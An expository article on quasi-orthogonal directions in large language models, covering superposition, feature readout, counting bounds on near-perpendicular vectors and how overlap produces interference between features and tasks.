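# Quasi-orthogonality in large language models and residual interference between tasks

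## Directions, features and tasks inside a language model

A set of vectors is quasi-orthogonal when every two of them are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. This matters for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they appear to represent properties of text as directions in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at exact right angles, but a model has to keep far more than d properties, facts and skills apart. The space can hold many more directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. However, each pair then overlaps a little, so one item can disturb another, which researchers call interference.

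### The hidden state

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) describes the first steps. A tokenizer splits the text and gives each token a number that only identifies a row in a learned table, so token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. Each row is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Every occurrence of "bank" starts from the same row. The network's layers then rewrite the list one after another, using the surrounding text, so "bank" in "river bank" ends up with different numbers from "bank" in "central bank". The list at any stage is the token's hidden state.

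Common models have widths of a few thousand numbers per token. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists widths of 4,096 for the version with 8 billion weights, 8,192 for the 70-billion version and 16,384 for the 405-billion version. The seven openly available models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) have widths from 1,600 to 5,376.

The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer changes the hidden state. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed while the model answers a question, but the hidden state is different for every token of every text. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP) transforms the hidden state at each position separately.

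In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, to make it follow instructions or write better code. Fine-tuning changes the existing weights, which the model also uses for its other abilities, so a change that helps one ability can damage another. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

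### Inner products and right angles

A list of d numbers is also an arrow in d-dimensional space. The inner product of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching entries. An arrow's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, so (3, 4) has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. "Direction" will always mean an arrow of length 1. The inner product of two directions equals the cosine of the angle between them, and we call it their overlap.

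The vector u = (1, 0) has zero overlap with (0, 1), so the two are perpendicular. Its overlap with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Its overlap with v = (0.1, 0.995) is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, so u and v are quasi-orthogonal under a definition that allows overlaps up to 0.1.

Now let a hidden state carry two units of u and three of v:

$$h = 2u + 3v = (2.3,\ 2.985)$$

The simplest way to estimate how much of u is in h is to take their inner product. This gives 2.3, though the true amount is 2. The extra 0.3 comes from v, and would be zero if v were exactly (0, 1).

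As Svozil stresses, perpendicularity means only that two directions do not disturb each other when something reads them by inner product. The corresponding concepts may still be logically related, appear together in text, or affect each other causally elsewhere in the model.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is in French". The idea that features correspond to directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it, the hidden state is a weighted sum:

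$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here M is the number of features, the vector a₁ is the direction in which the network represents the first feature (its representation vector), and z₁ is how strongly that feature is present. The hypothesis is only that the features combine into the hidden state as a plain sum. Detecting a feature such as French or sarcasm may still take a complicated calculation. Word vectors gave an early hint of this additive structure, since the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

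Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims that earlier writers often treated as one. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of the features' representation vectors, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Linear accessibility means that each feature's strength can be recovered, to within a small error, by taking the inner product of the hidden state with a fixed readout vector. A feature's readout vector can differ from its representation vector. In their example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are far from perpendicular, yet both features can be recovered exactly because the readout vector for each is perpendicular to the representation vector for the other. Anyone who reports that features are nearly perpendicular therefore has to say which vectors they compared.

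When a hidden state is a sum of more than d directions, many different sets of strengths can produce the same state. The scheme still works because the features are sparse, meaning that only a small number k of the M features are active on any one input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, which activates features for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, England and a decisive win. Features for cats or algebraic geometry stay at zero, so they add nothing to the sum and cause no interference.

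Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the network kept more of them but no longer at exact right angles, since features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. The networks that did this had a nonlinear output step, which can filter out small errors. Purely linear networks kept two features however sparse the features were. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

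It is less certain that large models really consist of such sums. The main tool for checking is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Peng and colleagues note, as reasons for doubt, that two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn different features, and that a broad feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary.

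Their own test supported the hypothesis more than these findings would suggest. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which condense a text into a single vector (of width 3,072 in one model and 4,096 in the other). About 70 percent of the directions in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions, against at most 15 percent for principal components, a standard method without sparsity. A "match" meant a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. That is far closer than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, but it is a loose standard for measuring overlaps of a few hundredths. The sparsity was also a setting of the autoencoders (128 active directions out of 131,072 in the largest), not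 something measured in the models themselves. The result makes it reasonable to speak of stable feature directions, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot's hidden state contains nothing else.

### Three things called "knowledge" or "a task"

When people say that a model keeps its knowledge or its tasks apart, feature directions are only one of the things they may mean. A feature direction is a vector in the model's d-dimensional hidden state space, and its overlap with another feature is the inner product of the two vectors.

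An association stored in a weight matrix is something else. Facts such as "the capital of France is Paris" have to persist when no text is being processed, so they must sit in the weights. The classical model gives each fact a key vector k, which stands for the question, and a value vector v, which stands for the answer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start from this model, in which a single matrix holds N facts as a sum of products:

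$$W = v_1 k_1^{\top} + v_2 k_2^{\top} + \dots + v_N k_N^{\top}$$

Multiplying W by the first key returns the first value plus an unwanted portion of every other value. Each unwanted portion is proportional to the overlap between that value's key and the first key, so it is zero when the keys are perpendicular.

Overlap between values also matters, because the model picks an answer by comparing its output with every candidate. Garcia and colleagues write the right answer's lead over a wrong one as a signal plus or minus cross-talk terms, one for each other fact. Each term is the product of a key similarity and a difference in value overlaps, so another fact reduces the lead only if its key resembles the question and its value favours the wrong answer over the right one. In their constructed feed-forward network, the key similarity is roughly the square of the overlap, so an overlap of 0.1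 gives a similarity of about 0.01.

Real feed-forward layers have a similar form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the usual account, in which each neuron has a key and a value. The key measures how well the hidden state matches a learned pattern, and the neuron adds the value to the hidden state in proportion to the match. But a neuron need not hold exactly one fact, and Garcia and colleagues point out that models that assume one fact per neuron underestimate how much can be stored.

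*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as retrieved when the right answer scores higher than every competitor. By that standard, interference can build up for a long time before it changes the answer, whereas the reading of a feature shifts as soon as that feature overlaps with another active one.

The remaining meaning of "task" is a change in weights. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives the common definition of a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. Adding several task vectors to the original model can combine skills, and subtracting one can remove a skill. Each vector has one entry per weight, so it has billions of entries, and the overlap between two tasks is the cosine between their vectors.

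Even then, the cosine depends on how each task's weight change is calculated. *ACLArena* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning in four domains, one after another, including mathematics and e-commerce. Subtracting the original weights from each successive checkpoint gave some high cosines because every later checkpoint also contains the earlier training. Isolating what each domain had added by itself left no cosine above 0.004 in absolute value. Unrelated vectors in a space of about eight billion dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so this result is weak evidence that the four skills don't interfere with each other.

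Measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour can give quite a different picture from measuring how it changes the weights. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* compares the shifts that fine-tuning produces in how strongly a model associates images with text prompts. Within one model, the shifts for different tasks had a mean cosine of 0.227, with wide variation between pairs. This figure cannot be compared directly with the one from *ACLArena*, which used different models and tasks, but the two kinds of measurement need not agree even within one model. If one round of fine-tuning changes only the third layer and another changes only the twentieth, the two weight changes are exactly perpendicular, yet both may push the hidden state in the same direction.

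### The claims and their support

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, bring all of this together in a short review of the literature on superposition. They make four claims:

- Near-perpendicular encoding limits interference between pieces of knowledge or between tasks.
- Some overlap remains all the same.
- The remaining overlap increases as more knowledge is added.
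- Larger models tend to be more orthogonal.

The passage relies on citations for these claims and gives no measurements. It cites only Meta's report *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) for the claim about growth with added knowledge. It cites both that report and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* for the claim that larger models are more orthogonal.

Both are engineering reports on how Meta built and evaluated its models. No heading in the table of contents of Touvron and colleagues' report concerns the geometry of hidden states. The architecture section of the Llama 3 report gives widths, layer counts and other settings, but no angles between internal directions. Pichat and colleagues cite no page, table or experiment in either report that would supply them. The Llama 3 report does show that the larger models are wider and score better. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter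 version gets 69.4 percent and the 405-billion-parameter version gets 87.3 percent. Better separation of directions is one of many conceivable causes of that gain.

Other citations in the same review also seem unreliable. For a finding about multilingual models, the review cites a paper on the visual inspection of structures, and its citation for "Haider et al." points to a paper on generating quantum code. Pichat and colleagues also write that perfect orthogonality "would imply infinite storage capacity", although requiring it limits the number of directions to d.

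The passage asserts the last two claims without supporting them. They may be true, but they are too vague to test. "More knowledge" could mean more features sharing one hidden state, more facts in one matrix, or more rounds of fine-tuning on one set of weights, and overlap might grow in one of these cases and not in another. "Larger" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the number of weights or to the width. From the smallest to the largest Llama 3 model, the number of weights grows about fiftyfold and the width only fourfold. If the number of features grows much faster than the width, a larger model's directions could be packed more tightly than a smaller one's.

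## What quasi-orthogonality means and how many directions fit

Two directions u and v are quasi-orthogonal at tolerance ε when their overlap lies between −ε and ε:

$$|u \cdot v| \le \varepsilon$$

A family of directions is quasi-orthogonal at tolerance ε when the overlap between every pair is at most ε in absolute value, so a single pair over the limit disqualifies the family, even among millions. The definition uses the absolute value because a negative overlap disturbs a reading as much as a positive one of the same size.

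Whether two directions count as quasi-orthogonal depends on the tolerance ε, the largest overlap allowed between them. Only exactly perpendicular pairs qualify when ε = 0, and every pair does when ε = 1. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, uses 0.1 and 0.01 as running examples and notes that neither value is special. A tolerance of 0.1 admits angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, and a tolerance of 0.01 admits angles within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle. A direction that has an overlap of 0.1 with a direction u equals 0.1u plus 0.995 times some direction perpendicular to u, so only 1 percent of its squared length lies along u.

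### Exact perpendicularity stops at d

Suppose the directions w₁, …, w_M are all perpendicular to each other, and some weighted sum of them is zero:

$$a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_M w_M = 0$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with w₁ removes every term except the first, which leaves a₁ = 0. The same step shows that every other coefficient is zero. The directions are therefore linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. A d-dimensional space holds at most d linearly independent vectors, so M is at most d.

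Allowing overlaps smaller than 1/d doesn't make room for more than d directions in a d-dimensional space. Any d + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero even though not all the coefficients are. Suppose the largest coefficient in absolute value is a_j, the coefficient of w_j. Taking the inner product of the weighted sum with w_j shows that a_j is minus a sum of d terms, each a coefficient times an overlap. If every overlap were below 1/d in absolute value, that sum would be too small to equal a_j, so at least one overlap must be 1/d or larger.

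In *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, Kainen and Kůrková state the same fact in terms of angles. Among d + 1 lines in d dimensions, some pair must miss a right angle by at least arcsin(1/d). In a plane, that is 30 degrees, because three lines cannot all be more than 60 degrees apart. At a width of 4,096, it is about 0.014 degrees, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.00024.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

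Fix a direction u and pick another direction X at random, favouring no part of the sphere. Turn the coordinate system so that u is the first axis. The overlap is then simply X₁, the first entry of X. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 because X has length 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u \cdot X)^2\right] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The typical size of the overlap is the square root of this, 1/√d. (The plain average is zero, since positive and negative overlaps are equally likely.)

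In three-dimensional space, the typical overlap is 0.58. The smallest Llama 3 model has a width of d = 4,096, as do LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B in Luisto's list. At that width, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. The overlap is half as large at the 16,384 dimensions of the largest Llama 3 model.

Whether an overlap is small therefore depends on the width. In three dimensions, only one random pair in ten has an overlap within 0.1 of zero, while in 4,096 dimensions practically every pair does. An overlap of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is 6.4 times the typical size, so two features with that overlap are far more aligned than random directions usually are, even though they are nearly perpendicular.

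### From one pair to an exponential family

To count how many directions fit, we first need to know how rare a large overlap is. The directions whose overlap with u is at least ε form a cap on the sphere, centred on u. Join every point of the cap to the centre of the sphere, which gives a cone with a rounded end. The cone takes up the same share of the ball's volume as the cap takes up of the sphere's surface. For ε up to about 0.7 the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1−ε²), and volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius. The cap's share of the sphere is therefore at most

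$$(1-\varepsilon^2)^{d/2} \le e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The directions whose overlap with u is below −ε form a cap of the same size around −u, so the chance that a random direction overlaps u by more than ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is under three in a billion.

Now draw M directions independently. They form M(M−1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair is bad can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual pairs. Mathematicians call this the union bound. It gives

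$$P(\text{some overlap exceeds } \varepsilon) \le \frac{M(M-1)}{2} \cdot 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2} < M^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

When M is no larger than exp(dε²/4), the right-hand side is at most 1. The chance of failure is then below 1, so at least one draw succeeds, and a quasi-orthogonal family of that size exists. For d = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2.

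We can guarantee more directions by choosing them one at a time instead of drawing them all at random. Each chosen direction rules out two caps, which together cover at most 2exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere. We can add another direction as long as the caps leave some of the sphere uncovered, so this process produces at least ½exp(dε²/2) directions, or about 390 million for d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1. Kainen and Kůrková state a theorem with the same expression but without the factor of one half.

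Nobody knows the maximum number of quasi-orthogonal directions. Luisto explains that finding it is a form of the sphere-packing problem, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions, such as 3, 8 and 24. An upper limit based on the area of the caps is 6.6 × 10⁷¹¹ directions for d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1. This method is too loose to be of practical use, since it would also allow about 10⁶¹⁸ exactly perpendicular directions when the correct number is 4,096.

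The guarantees can also fall far below what is possible. At a width of 768 and a tolerance of 0.1, choosing directions one at a time guarantees only 23, although the 768 coordinate axes qualify because they are orthogonal. Luisto estimates from simulations that the achievable number is between 1,000 and 100,000.

### Why the count is so sensitive to the tolerance

Both guarantees depend on the width d and the tolerance ε only through the product dε², which is the square of ε√d, the tolerance measured in units of the typical overlap. Because this product is in an exponent, either doubling ε or quadrupling d raises the guaranteed number of directions to its fourth power. At ε = 0.1, the random-draw guarantee therefore rises from 28,000 for the smallest Llama 3 model to about 6 × 10¹⁷ for the largest, which is four times as wide.

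Below the typical overlap there is hardly anything to gain. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, derive upper limits from a theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon. For any ε below 1/√d, the number of directions satisfies

$$M \le d \cdot \frac{1-\varepsilon^2}{1-d\varepsilon^2}$$

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, at most 6,936 directions can fit. Fewer than 2d directions fit whenever ε is at most 1/√(2d), which is about 0.011 at this width.

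An explicit construction gives 2d directions that overlap by no more than the typical amount, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. Luisto notes that a vector whose entries are all equal has only a small overlap with every coordinate axis. Because 4,096 is a power of two, there are 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors whose entries are each either 1/64 or −1/64. Each of these vectors overlaps every axis by exactly 1/64 in absolute value, so together with the axes they make 8,192 directions.

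| Tolerance ε, at d = 4,096 | Multiple of the typical overlap | How many directions fit |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.00024 | below 0.016 | exactly 4,096 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | between 4,096 and 6,936 |
| 0.0156 | 1 | at least 8,192 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | at least 28,000 by random draw, 390 million one at a time |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | at least 6 × 10¹⁷ by random draw, 2 × 10³⁵ one at a time |

For tolerances between 1/√d and one half, Chawin and Haviv give an upper limit of the form

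$$M \le 2^{\,c\, d\, \varepsilon^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

where c is a fixed constant whose value they leave open. Apart from constants, its exponent is larger than that of the guarantees only by the factor log(1/ε). So the explosive growth with dε² is close to the real behaviour of the maximum, and not just a product of the way the proofs work.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss route

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984, leads to the same kind of count. It shows that data can be compressed into fewer dimensions with little change in the distances between points. In Luisto's example, 10,000 greyscale images of a million pixels each are points in a million-dimensional space. About 7,000 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance between them correct to within 10 percent, and about 13,000 are enough for ten million images.

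In one common version, n points fit into d dimensions with every squared distance changed by a factor between 1 − η and 1 + η, provided that

$$d > \frac{8 \ln n}{\eta^2}$$

To get quasi-orthogonal directions out of this, start with M exactly perpendicular directions in a space of M dimensions, add the origin, and compress all M + 1 points. Including the origin keeps the lengths under control, because a vector's length is its distance from the origin. Call the compressed vectors y₁, …, y_M. Lengths and distances together determine inner products:

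$$2\, y_i \cdot y_j = \|y_i\|^2 + \|y_j\|^2 - \|y_i - y_j\|^2$$

Before compression, the right-hand side was 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Compression changes each squared length by at most η and the squared distance by at most 2η, so the inner product is at most 2η in absolute value. Svozil calculates that rescaling the vectors to length 1 can raise this to 2η/(1−η). The number of directions is again exponential in dε², but for small ε the exponent is only about dε²/32, compared with dε²/4 for the random draw.

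Because of that difference, the lemma guarantees very little at the widths of current models. A tolerance of 0.1 requires η = 0.048, and with d = 4,096 the condition then allows just three points, the origin and two directions. The lemma doesn't guarantee more directions than the d perpendicular axes until the width reaches about 37,000. (Luisto gives 29,748, using a slightly different conversion from ε to η.) The result is this weak because the lemma preserves distances within any set of points, which is a much stronger requirement than small overlaps. It is often the first result people cite, but it is a poor source for numbers about a particular language model. Svozil also warns against multiplying the lemma's exponential by the one from random directions, since both describe the same phenomenon.

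### What quasi-orthogonality is not

Quasi-orthogonality and linear independence do not imply each other. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1) are linearly independent but almost parallel, while any quasi-orthogonal family with more than d members is linearly dependent. A vector can also be nearly perpendicular to each of several directions and still lie in the space they span. In an example from Chawin and Haviv, the direction (0, 1) has an overlap of 0 with (1, 0) and of 0.1 with (0.995, 0.1), so it is quasi-orthogonal to each of them at a tolerance of 0.1. But subtracting 0.995 times (1, 0) from (0.995, 0.1) and multiplying the result by ten gives exactly (0, 1).

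Orthogonality is also different from statistical independence. Two features can have perpendicular directions even if they often occur together in text, and heavily overlapping directions even if they never do.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as superposed when each feature's direction overlaps another's and a single decoder can recover all of them to a stated accuracy. A quasi-orthogonal set, however large, doesn't meet this definition if no decoder can recover its features. The definition can apply even when the features don't outnumber the dimensions, so the paper separately counts how many features per dimension are recoverable.

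Superposition can also occur without quasi-orthogonality. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1, so their overlap is −1, as far from perpendicular as possible. A nonlinear decoder reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. It fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p² if each is independently active with a small probability p.

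The confusion with polysemantic neurons is the most common one. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features, and people often take this as a sign that a model has run out of perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues give a simple test case. Let two neurons store two features along the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

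$$a_1 = (0.707,\ 0.707), \qquad a_2 = (-0.707,\ 0.707)$$

Both neurons now respond to both features, so studying the neurons one by one would not separate the features. But the overlap of a₁ and a₂ is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the features do not interfere when a later layer reads them along a₁ and a₂. Rotating back recovers the original arrangement exactly. A random rotation of 4,096 perpendicular features would give every neuron a small share, typically 1/64, of every feature.

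A network can have good reason to use such an arrangement. To multiply two numbers x and y, it can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. Every neuron then responds to both inputs, although there are only two quantities in two dimensions and the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Mixed neurons are therefore weak evidence of crowding. The inference does work the other way round. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, each along some nonzero direction, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature.

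### From codes and word vectors to language models

The idea is older than language models. According to Kainen and Kůrková, it was already implicit in work by Rankin in 1955 and Wyner in 1967 on packing caps onto spheres. Richard Hamming observed in a textbook that an n-dimensional space has almost 2ⁿ "almost perpendicular lines" among the vectors in which each entry is +1 or −1. Kainen and Kůrková take this to mean that a random pair of such vectors is almost certainly close to perpendicular, which is a weaker claim than saying that every pair is.

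The neural network researcher Robert Hecht-Nielsen introduced the stricter notion before 1991. In 1992 he and Věra Kůrková named such collections "quasiorthogonal sets" and conjectured that their maximum size grows exponentially with the dimension. Kainen and Kůrková proved the conjecture in *Quasiorthogonal dimension of Euclidean spaces* (1993), which also showed that a small enough tolerance allows no more vectors than exact orthogonality does. Their proof treats the vectors with entries +1 and −1 as points of a network and links every pair whose overlap exceeds the tolerance. Each point has the same number of links, so a standard result about colouring networks guarantees a large set of points with no links between them. This argument is a discrete counterpart of choosing directions one at a time.

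V. Kreinovich, in a commentary on the 1993 paper for Reliable Computing, suggested using quasi-orthogonality to classify complicated objects such as medical patients. Suppose each patient has thousands of measurements, and each measurement is assigned its own direction in a smaller space. If at most A of a patient's measurements are abnormal, and each deviates from normal by at most 1, then mapping patients into the smaller space changes the squared distance between any two of them by at most 4A²ε. This bound is small when few measurements are abnormal, just as interference between features in a language model is small when few features are active.

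Random indexing applies the idea to word meaning. A classical word-space model builds a very large table of how often each word appears in each context, then compresses it. Random indexing avoids building the table. It gives each context a random vector of mostly zeros with a few +1s and −1s, and represents each word as the sum of the vectors for the contexts it appears in. New texts only add terms to the sums, whereas the classical method has to repeat its compression. Random indexing is part of high-dimensional computing, which represents symbols with long random vectors whose near-perpendicularity keeps the symbols distinct.

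Kainen and Kůrková describe a construction that yields about 16.6 million sparse vectors in 1,000 dimensions, each with ten nonzero entries and no two with an overlap above 0.2. The guarantee for randomly drawn vectors at the same width and tolerance is about 22,000. The 16.6 million figure relies on a formula that is exact only in the limit of large dimensions.

### Available room and used room

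In high-dimensional computing, engineers choose the vectors, so they know that the directions are random and how many there are. In a language model, training determines the directions and their number. Even the right value of d is uncertain, because hidden states may barely vary along some of the model's dimensions. Svozil therefore asks anyone making a numerical claim to report the model, the layer, the sample of texts and the rule for discarding nearly unused dimensions. For example, if the hidden states of a model of width 4,096 effectively filled only 1,000 dimensions, the random-draw guarantee at a tolerance of 0.1 would drop from 28,000 directions to 12, even though 1,000 dimensions can hold 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions.

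More fundamentally, Svozil cautions that the exponential count proves only that certain families of directions exist. It is not evidence that a trained model has learned such a family, or that it uses more than a small part of the available room.

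## How overlap between directions becomes interference

Suppose a hidden state h contains two features, with directions a₁ and a₂ and strengths z₁ and z₂. Reading the first feature by inner product gives

$$a_1 \cdot h = z_1 + z_2\,(a_1 \cdot a_2)$$

The first term is the correct answer, and the second is the readout interference, which was 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 in the earlier example.

When k features are active, each of the others adds one such term to the reading of feature j:

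$$a_j \cdot h = z_j + \sum_{i \ne j} z_i\,(a_j \cdot a_i)$$

Inactive features drop out, so the error has only k − 1 terms, however many features the model stores. (If feature j is itself inactive, the reading should be zero and all k active features disturb it.)

### The worst case and the random case

The size of the sum depends on whether its terms cancel. Svozil shows that if no overlap exceeds ε in magnitude, the error is at most ε times the sum of the other strengths. It reaches that limit when every overlap has magnitude ε and all the terms have the same sign. If every strength is 1, the limit is (k − 1)ε.

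Random directions do much better, because their overlaps are negative as often as positive. When we square the sum and take the average, the products of different terms average to zero and only the squares remain. Each squared overlap averages 1/d, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{error}^2\right] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \ne j} z_i^2$$

With all strengths equal to 1, the typical error is √((k−1)/d).

| Active features k, at d = 4,096 | Typical error, random directions | Worst case at ε = 0.05 |
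|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 2.45 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 24.95 |

With 50 active features, the random error is about a tenth of the signal, while the worst case is more than twice the signal.

The random estimate holds only if the overlaps average zero. If every pair of the 50 directions had an overlap of 0.02, the error would be 49 × 0.02 = 0.98. An overlap of 0.02 is barely above the typical size at this width, so no single pair would look unusual.

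Strong features also add disproportionately to the error, because the formula sums squared strengths. Raising one of the 49 interfering features from strength 1 to strength 10 increases the typical error from 0.11 to 0.19. A feature of strength 0.1 would then be hard to detect.

### Active features matter more than stored features

The number of stored features, M, appears in neither formula. It matters indirectly, because a model that reads all M features has more chances of hitting an unusually large error. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact distribution of the readings when the directions and the set of active features are random. For a given hidden state, the readings of the inactive features are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a typical size of about √(k/d). The largest of M such draws is roughly

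$$\sqrt{\frac{2k \ln M}{d}}$$

For a million stored features, 50 of them active, this comes to a little under 0.6 at a width of 4,096. Doubling the number of active features to 100 raises it by a factor of √2. The number of stored features would have to grow from a million to a trillion to produce the same increase. A wide hidden state can therefore hold a very large number of features, but only if each text activates few of them at a time.

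### Representation vectors and readout vectors

If a later layer reads feature j with a separate readout vector b_j, the reading becomes

$$b_j \cdot h = z_j\,(b_j \cdot a_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} z_i\,(b_j \cdot a_i)$$

For an accurate reading, b_j · a_j should be close to 1 and b_j · a_i close to 0 for every other feature i. Garg and colleagues point out that a feature's representation vector therefore has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' readout vectors, but not necessarily to their representation vectors.

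Their example of "cat" and "happy" works with these coordinates:

$$a_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad a_{\text{happy}} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

$$b_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ -0.75), \qquad b_{\text{happy}} = (0,\ 1.25)$$

Suppose "cat" and "happy" have the representation vectors a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6, and are read with the vectors b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25). Each readout vector is orthogonal to the other concept's representation vector, since b_cat · a_happy = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and b_happy · a_cat = 0. A text with two units of "cat" and three of "happy" has the hidden state 2a_cat + 3a_happy = (3.8, 2.4). Reading "cat" with a_cat gives 3.8, nearly double the true value, because the overlap with "happy" adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The readout vectors recover the exact values, with b_cat giving 3.8 − 1.8 = 2 and b_happy giving 1.25 × 2.4 = 3.

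Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's readout vector can point in a very different direction from its representation vector. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, we start with quasi-orthogonal directions c₁, …, c_M and add two extra dimensions with unit vectors p and q. Each feature gets the representation vector c_i + 3p and the readout vector c_i + 3q. Since p and q are perpendicular to each other and to every c_i, the inner product of one feature's readout vector with another's representation vector is still c_i · c_j, so interference is as low as before. Yet any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's readout vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own representation vector.

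The construction needs long vectors, though (length √10, or about 3.2, in this example), and a long readout vector amplifies any noise in the hidden state. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide and vectors for different features are nearly perpendicular, as in the familiar picture.

Choosing better readout vectors can eliminate interference only when the number of features, M, is at most the number of dimensions, d. For larger M, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a lower limit on the average squared interference for any readout vectors that return each feature's own strength in full. When M is much larger than d, this limit corresponds to interference of about 1/√d per pair, the same as for random directions. In seven tests with random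 directions and the best possible readout vectors, the average squared interference was within 0.05 percent of the limit. So when a model stores far more features than it has dimensions, no choice of such readout vectors can make interference much lower on average than it is with random directions.

### How much width linear reading needs

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a hidden state must be to guarantee accurate linear readings. They require one fixed set of representation and readout vectors to keep all M readings within δ of the true values for every input that has at most k active features with strengths between −1 and 1.

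A width of order k² log M is enough. The proof uses the same vector for representation and readout, and it allows each overlap to be at most δ/k. Even if all k active features push in the same direction, the total error is then at most k × δ/k = δ. The random-draw count from the previous section guarantees M directions at tolerance ε once d reaches 4 ln M/ε². Putting in ε = δ/k gives

$$d = \frac{4k^2 \ln M}{\delta^2}$$

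For a million features and a permitted error of 0.5, four active features need a width of about 3,500, which fits within the 4,096 dimensions of a small language model. Fifty active features would need about 553,000.

A better arrangement could conceivably avoid the factor k², especially with separate readout vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that it can't do so by much, because the width must be at least of order

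$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{M}{k}$$

The proof starts from an M-by-M table of the inner products b_i · a_j, whose diagonal entries are close to 1. Because the vectors have d coordinates, the table has rank at most d, meaning that every row is a combination of at most d of the rows. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must be larger than δ/k.

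A single entry of that size causes little error, but a row with at least 2k of them is enough to violate the guarantee. At least k of those entries have the same sign, and an input that activates only k features whose entries share that sign, at full strength, produces an error larger than δ.

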